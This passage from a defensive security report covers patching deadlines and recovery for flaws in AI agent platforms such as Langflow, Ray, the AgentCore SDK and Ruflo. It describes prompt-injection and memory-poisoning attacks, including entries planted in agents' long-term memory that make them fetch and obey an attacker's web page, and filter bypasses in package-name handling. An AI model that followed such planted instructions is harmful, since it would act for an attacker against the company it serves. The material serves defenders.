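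Any flaw in the catalog has a patching deadline of 14 days or less. Giving an attacker total control doesn't by itself make a flaw more urgent. If the flaw is not in the catalog, is hard to exploit automatically and is on an internal system, it can wait for the next scheduled upgrade or rebuild, even if its CVSS score is critical.

The deadlines depend on current circumstances. For example, an agency can change its deadline by taking a system off the internet, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, requires matching rules by the same date, so some private customers of those services may benefit too.

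The exposure question fits agents poorly. CERT/CC counts a system as exposed if untrusted people can reach it over a public network. The retailer's agent sits behind a login on an internal network, so it would not count as exposed, even though a supplier's spreadsheet can carry hostile text to the model. For flaws that work through the model, it would be safer to treat the agent as exposed whenever outsiders' text reaches it. For a flaw in the framework's web server, CERT/CC's test is the right one, but there will still be disputes about how to apply it. For example, runZero, a security company, asks whether an internal system becomes exposed when somebody discovers a flaw in the firewall protecting it.

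Prompt injection complicates the question about control as well. CERT/CC's definition of partial control includes attacks with only a low random chance of giving total control, which could include an attack that the model usually refuses. CISA nonetheless rated the flaw in Langflow's CSV Agent automatable with total impact. With those ratings, the deadline is three days for a public server, even without a KEV listing, and 60 days for an internal one. If CISA had instead judged the attack hard to automate and its impact partial because the model is unreliable, the public server would have had 60 days and the internal one until its next upgrade.

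### One Langflow flaw on two servers

Suppose the retailer runs two Langflow servers. One is on the internet and hosts a chatbot that answers suppliers' questions about deliveries. The other is on the internal network, where analysts use it to work with forecasts. Both have CVE-2026-55255, the flaw that lets one user run another's flow.

NVD's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026) shows that CISA listed the flaw on 7 July 2026, with a due date of 10 July. SOCRadar reports that CISA also assessed the flaw as not automatable, with total impact.

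| | Public server | Internal server |
|---|---|---|
| Before the listing | 14 days | Next upgrade |
| After the listing | 3 days, plus check | 14 days |
| Due date | 10 July | 21 July |
| After the listing, if attackers can automate the attack | 3 days, plus check | 3 days, plus check |

The catalog lists only 10 July, the patching deadline for publicly exposed systems, and tells owners to judge each system's exposure. A company that reads only the date will treat every server as exposed. This is safe, but it may take time needed to patch another flaw.

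CISA's answer on automation is debatable. An attacker can't guess a flow's identifier, so the attack works only if something else reveals one. But on the server that Sysdig watched, the attacker requested a list of flows and used the identifiers from it 20 seconds later. Clark thinks a script did all of this. If the retailer's internal server also shows users one another's identifiers, the retailer should treat the attack as automatable and patch that server in three days too.

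### The Ray flaw

Ray's dashboard runs code submitted to it because Ray is designed to run submitted jobs. Many developers run Ray on their own computers. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), written for Ray's developer Anyscale, explains how a web page could send code to one of those copies.

Ray was meant to block requests from web pages by rejecting any whose browser-identification header began the way browsers' headers usually do. But Firefox and Safari let a page's script change that header. Browsers also stop a page on one site from freely using another site's services. The attackers' page got around this with DNS rebinding, in which a site's name first points to the attacker's server and then to the visitor's own machine, so the browser treats both as one site. A developer only had to visit the page, or be shown a malicious advertisement, for commands to run on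 their computer. Chrome doesn't let scripts change the header, so its users weren't at risk from this attack.

The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, by replacing the header check with proper controls on which sites can send requests. They also added an optional access token, which a hostile page can't read or guess. MITRE's *Ray is vulnerable to RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025) gives the flaw a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.4. It also records that CISA, in its first assessment two days after publication, judged the flaw not automatable and its impact total.

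Those answers would have let a developer's laptop go unpatched until its next upgrade under the directive's table. CISA then listed the flaw on 17 August 2026, almost nine months after the fix, and gave agencies three days to patch it. A company that patched by severity or used VulnCheck's list, which included the flaw five months before CISA's did, would have done better here than one that followed the table.

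The table's deadline for a laptop after the listing is less clear. A laptop on a home or office network isn't publicly exposed in CERT/CC's sense, so under CISA's original answer on automation the deadline would be 14 days. But stack.watch describes the exploitation as automatable, and in that case the deadline would be three days wherever the machine is. A company could reasonably update its developers' laptops immediately without settling which deadline applies, since the fix had been available since November.

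### Where the service account's permissions come in

None of the four questions covers what the service account can do. "Total" impact means an attacker controls the vulnerable software or can read everything on its system. CISA gives one answer for each flaw, so that answer is the same whether a company's Langflow server has no cloud account or has one that can edit a whole project.

Suppose the retailer's public chatbot has no service account and stores no passwords, while its internal server can read every region's forecast. The table still sets the shorter patching deadline for the chatbot. Attackers may reach the chatbot first, but someone who got into the internal server, for example by using an analyst's stolen password, could do far more damage.

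The retailer could add its own question about whether code on the server can reach important data elsewhere. If it can, the retailer could move the server to the next shorter deadline, which for the internal server means three days instead of 14. It shouldn't lengthen the deadline if the code can't reach such data, because even a server with no permissions is useful in a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The attacker that Sysdig watched tried to install further software on the machine, and Clark infers from similar attacks that the aim was to add it to a botnet.

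For CVE-2026-55255, the things to check include the credentials in users' flows as well as the server's own account. When an attacker runs another user's flow, the flow uses whatever credentials its owner put in it. Clark says these often include keys for model providers, cloud credentials and database passwords, and the attacker sent a request asking the flow to reveal its keys.

Clark argues that on a platform hosting many customers, this flaw can be more serious than the one that lets an attacker run code. The platform may confine the attacker's code to the attacker's own sandbox, but it runs the victim's flow with the victim's credentials. On a server that only one company uses, running code gives an attacker everything this flaw could.

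### How quickly attackers move

Attackers exploited CVE-2026-33017 within about 20 hours of its disclosure. According to an earlier Sysdig report, they built working attacks from the advisory itself and used them to steal keys and credentials. CISA took eight days to list the flaw and gave agencies another 14, so its deadline fell 22 days after the advisory.

The table shows how CISA's deadlines for Langflow flaws have shortened. The oldest entry comes from Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), and the third comes from thrunt's *Langflow Origin Validation Error Vulnerability* (2026).

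| Flaw | Added to KEV | Due | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 5 May 2025 | 26 May 2025 | 21 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 25 March 2026 | 8 April 2026 | 14 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 21 May 2026 | 4 June 2026 | 14 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 7 July 2026 | 10 July 2026 | 3 |

Langflow's problems continued over the summer. Field Effect (2026) reported that CISA listed CVE-2026-9198, a flaw scored 9.8, on 4 August, about a month after its disclosure. On 1 September, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768, which also lets outsiders run code without logging in. A company that exposes Langflow to the internet should probably expect more of these and decide in advance who will patch it at a weekend.

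The new directive would have helped with CVE-2026-33017 because it applies even without a KEV listing. If CISA had judged the flaw automatable with total impact, which seems likely given how attackers used it, agencies would have had three days to fix a public server instead of 22. The first victims would still have been attacked more than two days before that deadline.

Few of the other flaws drew attacks so soon. Sysdig saw the first attack on CVE-2026-55255 six days after its advisory, and VulnCheck listed the Ray flaw as exploited after three and a half months. Attackers also keep using old flaws, so a company that has missed a deadline still has good reason to patch. In November 2026, social media posts collected by Intruder described an attack on a decoy server through CVE-2025-3248, 19 months after the flaw's publication. The attacker was looking for keys to AI services.

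Attackers can also find flaws themselves. Amazon reported in November 2026 that attackers' AI agents had found a flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images, in 11 minutes. If attackers find a flaw before the software's maintainers do, there is no patch to install and no CVE number to look up, so a patching deadline can't help. The company then has to rely on the steps it has already taken to keep the server off the internet and limit what the server's account can do.

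### Whether companies can patch in three days

Most organisations patch far more slowly than the directive requires. CISA officials cited Verizon figures showing that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The median full fix took 43 days.

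Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA and now works at runZero, calls a three-day turnaround across large federal systems "Herculean". In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley describes the deadlines as "bordering on unrealistic" and worries that people will treat them as a standard for every company. A commentary in SC Media objects that a blanket three-day rule doesn't account for how government systems work.

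CISA's Chris Butera told reporters that CISA chose three days over 24 hours because agencies should be able to meet that deadline. It applies to only some flaws. Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* reports that when CISA analyzed one large agency, only 1% of the flaws found on its systems needed fixing in three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Agencies are meant to use the time they save on the second group to fix the first.

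That is encouraging, but it covers only one agency, and the 1% may grow. CISA had set three-day deadlines for 31 KEV entries by the day it issued the directive, and Beardsley expects many more. The average also doesn't show differences between systems, and in a large agency that 1% of flaws could all be on old servers that are risky to restart.

An agent framework is often easier to update than an old government system. The retailer may have only a couple of Langflow servers, and the fix is usually a new version of one package. The harder part is finding every copy, including those on developers' laptops, and making sure the new version doesn't break flows that staff rely on. A company could prepare for both before the next flaw appears by keeping a list of installations and a few test flows.

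If the retailer can't patch its public server in time, it can take the server off the internet, which for CVE-2026-55255 extends the deadline from three days to 14. The retailer can also remove the server's service account or cut its permissions. This doesn't extend the directive's deadline, but it limits what an attacker could take while staff test the update. Wiley notes that the directive's guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch, for which such measures may be a company's only options.

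If a listed flaw is automatable and gives total control, the deadline is three days even if the server has been taken off the internet, because an attacker who gets onto the internal network by another route could use the flaw at once. For CVE-2026-55255, CISA tells agencies to stop using the product if they can't mitigate the flaw. For the retailer, that would mean switching off the suppliers' chatbot for a few days, which is a nuisance but probably cheaper than a break-in.

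## Installing the fix, checking it and recovering

Who has to install a fix depends on who runs the faulty code. A cloud provider patches its own hosted services. A library inside the retailer's agent stays vulnerable until the retailer's developers upgrade it. If the retailer runs a whole platform, as it does with its Langflow servers, it also has to manage the platform's settings, database and network access.

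| | Hosted service | Library inside an agent | Platform the company runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The provider | The developers who build the agent | The staff who run the servers |
| Where to look for affected copies | Agents and roles created before the change | Lock files, container images, laptops and copied code | Every installation, including trial copies on laptops |
| How to confirm the fix | Repeat a harmless test of the old behaviour | Check which version the running agent has loaded | Check the running version, then the settings and open ports |

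### When the provider installs the fix

Customers of a hosted service usually can't see a version number, and they may not learn when the provider changed something. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an attack on AgentCore that the security company Zenity published in October. An outsider could get the credentials of a public agent's role by chatting with the agent. The default role gave access to all other AgentCore agents in the same account and region. AWS called this expected and documented behaviour, but it changed the service twice after Zenity's first report.

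On 14 February 2026, AWS switched AgentCore to a stricter metadata service that ignores simple web requests. Newly deployed agents start with it, so a company with older agents would be wise to redeploy them. AWS also cut the default role's permissions sometime between 22 June and 29 September, which Zenity found by retesting the role.

The cut may not help existing customers, because changing the template for new roles doesn't necessarily change roles that already exist. These customers still have to check the policy in their own account.

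Customers can subscribe to a feed of AWS's *Release notes* for AgentCore, but a direct test is better evidence that a fix works. BeyondTrust (2026) reports that AWS has closed the DNS leak in the interpreter's Sandbox mode. A company that depends on this mode could test the fix by looking up a domain name it owns from inside the interpreter and checking that the request never reaches the domain's name server.

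### Finding every copy of a library

A flaw in AgentCore's Python software development kit (SDK) is harder to remove because each customer has its own copies of the SDK. Developers often pin a library, which means telling the installer to use one exact version, so that an update can't unexpectedly break the agent. If the SDK is pinned to a vulnerable version, rebuilding the agent doesn't remove the flaw.

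The SDK may also be an indirect dependency, a library that another library requires, so it may not appear in the file where developers list the packages they want. A lock file is a better place to search because it records the exact version of every package the installer chose. Developers should also search their container images, since an image built in May still contains the library versions from May.

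Scanning tools do much of this by comparing installed versions with public databases, but new flaws take time to appear there. AWS announced the second of the two SDK flaws described below on 23 July 2026. GitLab's database had an entry the next day, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3551* (2026), which lists each affected version, didn't appear until 4 August. In the 12 days between the announcement and the OSV entry, a scanner that relied only on OSV could have missed a vulnerable agent.

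Scanners generally can't find code that a developer has copied into another project. AWS tells customers to patch any copies themselves. The simplest way to find these copies is to search the company's code for the name of the faulty function.

The exact package name matters too. AWS's package is `bedrock-agentcore`, but its GitHub repository is `bedrock-agentcore-sdk-python`. PyPI (2026) also lists `bedrock-agentcore-sdk`, a package by a different author, at version 10.0.2. Nothing suggests that it is malicious, but a developer could install it by mistake. A hurried check that the version number is above 1.18.1 would then pass, even though the agent might still have the vulnerable library.

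After upgrading, the developers have to rebuild the agent, redeploy it and replace any copies that are still running. They should then have the running agent report which version it has loaded. For the AgentCore SDK, they need to check the program that calls the code interpreter. The attacker's command runs inside the sandbox, but the faulty function is in the caller's copy of the SDK, so a list of the sandbox's packages may not reveal the flaw.

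PyPI also publishes a fingerprint of each file and a signed record of where it was built. A company can use these to confirm that it has AWS's unaltered file, but they don't show that the file is safe. For example, those on AWS's *Bedrock AgentCore SDK* page are for version 1.6.1, which contains a fix that failed.

### A package name that became a command

A program written by a model may need a Python package that the sandbox doesn't have. The SDK's `install_packages` function adds the package's name to a command for pip, Python's standard installer, and sends the command to the code interpreter, where a shell runs it. An outsider might be able to supply the name through text that the agent reads or through a repository's list of required packages.

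The function originally rejected names containing any of five characters: the semicolon, ampersand, vertical bar, backtick and dollar sign. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that this list left out the line break, as did the ag2 framework's filter. AWS's bulletin of 17 June 2026 describes another weakness. A "name" could be a pip option, such as one that makes pip download packages from an attacker's server or one that exposes files in the sandbox. The bulletin identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-12530 and lists versions from 1.1.3 up to, but not including, 1.6.1 as affected.

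AWS had already released version 1.6.1 in April. It replaced the list of forbidden characters with a pattern that a package name had to match. Allowlists like this are usually safer, but this one accepted almost anything inside the square brackets that pip uses for optional extras after a package name. Sergio Garcia, the BeyondTrust researcher who had found the first flaw, put text there that the shell would run as a command before starting pip.

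This second flaw is CVE-2026-16796. AWS's bulletin of 23 July lists all versions before 1.18.1 as affected, while Smith lists only 1.6.1 to 1.18.0. Both recommend installing 1.18.1 or later, so customers don't have to work out which is right.

The inadequate fix was in 19 releases. A customer who read the June bulletin and installed 1.6.1 was still vulnerable, and no better version was available until July. In the bulletin, AWS advised anyone who couldn't upgrade to install packages only from a fixed list of approved names written into the application. This workaround would have stopped both attacks, because no outsider's text would have reached the function. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2395*, the record for the first flaw, still gives 1.6.1 as the fixed version, so a company has to check the records for both flaws.

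Version 1.18.1 tightens the pattern and also quotes each package name. The shell passes correctly quoted text to pip as a single piece of data, whatever characters it contains, and doesn't look for commands in it. Quoting therefore removes the need to predict which names the shell might misread. The earlier fixes relied on such predictions, and each missed some cases.

The tighter pattern is still necessary because quoting only affects the shell. If a quoted name is one of pip's options, pip will still treat it as an option. An ordinary name can also belong to a harmful package, whose code pip may run during installation. These risks are probably why AWS still tells customers who have upgraded not to pass untrusted or model-generated names to the function (Mascellino, 2026, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*).

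An attacker could get AWS credentials only if untrusted text reached the function, the SDK version was vulnerable, and the interpreter had a role attached. A company with many agents can first upgrade those that meet all three conditions. It should still upgrade the rest, since a developer may attach a role later.

### A test for any fix

A reviewer can use this history to judge other fixes by finding the program that ran the outsider's text as code, such as a shell or a Python evaluator, and asking whether it could still do so if the check in front of it missed a malicious input. If it could, the fix depends on the check catching every such input.

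Version 1.6.1 of the SDK fails this test because the shell still reads the name as part of a command. CrewAI's addition of `ctypes` to its list of forbidden modules fails for a similar reason. Network-AI's fix passes because no shell reads the command any more. Langflow's fix for public flows also passes, because the server no longer accepts code from visitors. Semantic Kernel's search fix is harder to judge because the framework still evaluates an expression and relies on a check to make that safe, but the check permits only a few simple operations.

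The reviewer should then repeat the test for the next program that receives the text. In the AgentCore case that program is pip, and repeating the test there would show the reviewer that quoting alone isn't enough.

For open-source software, reading the code change is often quick, and GitLab's entry for the second AgentCore flaw links to it. It also helps to try, on a test system, harmless inputs similar to the reported attack. Testing only the reported attack would have been misleading here, because version 1.6.1 blocked it but was still vulnerable.

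A fix that fails this test is still worth installing because it stops at least the publicized attack. But the company should keep its workaround in place and expect another update.

### What a flawed version leaves behind

A good fix doesn't always repair what the old version produced. The AgentCore CLI, AWS's command-line tool for deploying agents, could import an existing agent by writing a Python file for it. Another user of the same AWS account with permission to link agents could put text in the agent's settings that became code in that file. The code would run with the credentials of whoever ran the imported agent.

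AWS fixed the tool in version 0.14.2, but upgrading doesn't clean files the tool has already written. AWS's *CVE-2026-11393* (2026) therefore tells customers to remove each affected agent, import it again with the new version and redeploy it.

Versions 1.4.8 and 1.5.0 of the AgentCore SDK copied users' full prompts and the agent's full answers into the customer's logs, where anyone with log access could see them. Version 1.5.1 stopped this. AWS's *CVE-2026-15737* (2026) also tells customers to delete the sensitive text from their existing logs. Customers should also change any passwords that users typed into the chat.

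### The Ruflo flaw

A company has much more to repair when an attacker may already have used a flaw. Ruflo is an open-source platform for running groups of agents with the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. Its default installation included a service called the MCP bridge, which let other programs use the agents' tools. Mote explains in *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* that the bridge accepted network connections without a login and offered 233 tools, one of which ran shell commands. The flaw, CVE-2026-59726, has a severity score of 10. A company's firewall determined whether outsiders could reach its installation.

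The security company Noma reported the flaw on 30 June 2026, and Ruflo's maintainer merged a fix within hours. Version 3.16.3 accepts connections only from the same machine by default and requires a login if the operator opens the bridge to the network. It also turns off the shell tool by default and requires a login for the database. The maintainer added automatic tests to keep later changes from restoring the old defaults.

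This is a very good response and passes the test above, because a stranger's request no longer reaches the shell. But much of the fix is in the default settings, so a company that runs Ruflo with an edited copy of the old settings file may keep the old behaviour after upgrading. To check, its staff can try to connect to the bridge and the database from another machine. Both attempts should fail unless the company has deliberately opened these services, in which case the services should require a login.

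An attacker who got in before the fix could have copied the company's keys for AI providers, read stored conversations and altered the database. The attacker could also have written to AgentDB, where Ruflo stores patterns that its agents learn from and use later. The upgrade doesn't reverse any of this. A copied key still works on the attacker's computer. Forkast notes that AgentDB's entries survive updates, and Ruflo's own guidance warns that "a patched redeploy alone does NOT undo poisoning."

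Altered memory can be worse than a stolen key because the company's own agent carries out the attack. In Zenity's attack on AgentCore, the researchers added entries to other agents' long-term memory so that the agents would fetch a web page before every answer and follow the instructions there. The stolen AWS credentials would expire within hours, but the memory entries would remain, and the attacker could change the instructions at any time by editing the page.

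### Recovering in the right order

SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026) gives the main steps for Ruflo: replace the keys, check the memory and rebuild the containers from a clean image. The order matters, because some steps can undo others or destroy evidence. For most agent platforms, a sensible order is:

1. **Isolate the system.** Block its network connections, but don't delete it. While hostile code is still running with network access, it can copy new keys as soon as the company installs them, or request another token from the metadata service.
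2. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the disks, logs, database and agent memory before changing them. Rebuilding the system destroys the attacker's files, which may be the only way to find out what the attacker did.
3. **Revoke tokens and keys.** Cancel everything that code in the environment could have read, including keys for AI providers, database passwords and refresh tokens.
4. **Rebuild from a clean image.** Use the fixed version and an image from before the intrusion or from a trusted source. Upgrading the old machine leaves any program that the attacker installed.
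5. **Inspect the memory and stored tools.** These are often in a database outside the container, so they survive the rebuild. Check them before the new agent reads them.
6. **Narrow the account.** Do this before the agent goes back into service. Otherwise the next flaw will give an attacker the same access.

If an attacker is already using a stolen key elsewhere, isolating the agent won't stop the attacker, so the company should revoke the key immediately, even if it hasn't finished copying the evidence.

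A cloud account's temporary tokens normally work until they expire, even if the company deletes the machine that requested them. On AWS, an administrator can revoke them by denying all requests made with a role's credentials from before a chosen time. Legitimate programs that use the role will then fail until they get new credentials. Hostile code still running on the machine could get new credentials too, which is another reason to isolate the machine first. To revoke tokens that a platform issues itself, the company has to replace the key that signs them. Otherwise, an attacker who has copied that key, as the Langflow file-reading flaw allowed, can keep making valid logins.

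The stored tools to check include add-ons, saved sessions, connections to tool servers and any agents that nobody at the company remembers creating. A Ruflo attacker could have used the stolen keys to run a group of agents at the company's expense, so the bills from the AI provider are worth checking too.

### Deciding whether to keep the memory

Checking an agent's memory is the hardest step. A planted instruction may look like an ordinary note, and Mote points out that the agent may have summarised it, copied it or merged it into another entry. Staff can search for web addresses and phrases that sound like commands, but such a search, like a list of forbidden characters, can miss anything that nobody thought to include.

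GajShield's *Ruflo MCP flaw lets unauthenticated attackers run commands and poison AI memory* suggests comparing the AI memory with a trusted backup and resetting the memory if the company can't show that it is intact. A backup helps only if it was made before the intrusion, and the company may not know when the intrusion began.

Resetting the memory is safer but erases what the agent has learned. The retailer could easily accept this because its agent gets its facts from spreadsheets and forecasts, so analysts would only have to repeat a few preferences. A company whose agents have built up a year of notes on customers would lose much more. Mote would prefer a clean rebuild when the memory's integrity is in doubt, but argues that this can't become the normal way to recover. He wants platforms to record where each entry came from and let operators return to an earlier version. Until platforms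 do this, a company can at least make dated copies of its agents' memory and store them where the agents' accounts can't write.

The company also has to check other systems the agent could change. At the retailer, an attacker might have replaced saved results in the forecast bucket, and an analyst could use the false figures long after the agent is clean.

### Searching the logs for past misuse

A company has to find out whether anyone exploited the flaw before it can decide how much of this work to do. AWS records calls to its services in a log called CloudTrail. According to BeyondTrust, CloudTrail by default records who creates an AgentCore resource and which role they pass to it, but not who uses the resource afterwards. The customer has to turn on "data events" for AgentCore to record that use.

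A data event records who made a call, when, from which IP address and to which resource. It doesn't record the command or code the caller submitted. If AWS keeps that at all, it does so in separate logs.

| AgentCore resource | Creating it | Using it | Commands or code submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime and Harness | Logged by default | Logged only with data events | Shell commands logged by default |
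| Code Interpreter | Logged by default | Logged only with data events | Logged only if the customer turns on application logs |
| Custom Browser | Logged by default | Logged only with data events | Actions inside the browser not logged |

The third column depends on a setting that has to be on before the attack, because AWS can't fill in missing events later. Reading a file in S3 is also a data event, so by default CloudTrail would have no record of someone downloading the retailer's forecasts. AWS charges extra to log data events, but a company that can't afford to log them all could log them just for its agents and the storage those agents can reach.

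For the package-name flaws, the interpreter's application logs are the most useful because they should contain the installation commands. A reviewer can look for commands that contain more than package names. The logs also record the interpreter's output, which included the stolen credentials in BeyondTrust's demonstration, so the company should let very few people read them.

BeyondTrust recommends an alert for any submitted command that mentions the metadata service's address. Ordinary programs rarely name the address, so this is a good way to catch a careless attacker, but it could miss one who disguises the address. It could also miss an attack like Zenity's, in which the agent's own web tool made the request and nobody submitted a shell command.

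CloudTrail can show what an attacker did with stolen credentials. Requests from an unfamiliar address, made under a role normally used only from AgentCore, are strong evidence of theft. If the attacker works from inside the sandbox, the requests come from the usual place under the usual role, and Mascellino reports that BeyondTrust warned they can look like legitimate activity. The reviewer then has to look for unusual access, such as the northern analysts' agent opening the southern forecast.

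CloudTrail keeps only 90 days of history unless the retailer has arranged to store its logs for longer. If an intrusion in April is discovered in September, there may be no record left. If the logs are missing or logging was never on, the retailer should assume that the attacker read everything the role could read, and should check everything the role could change.
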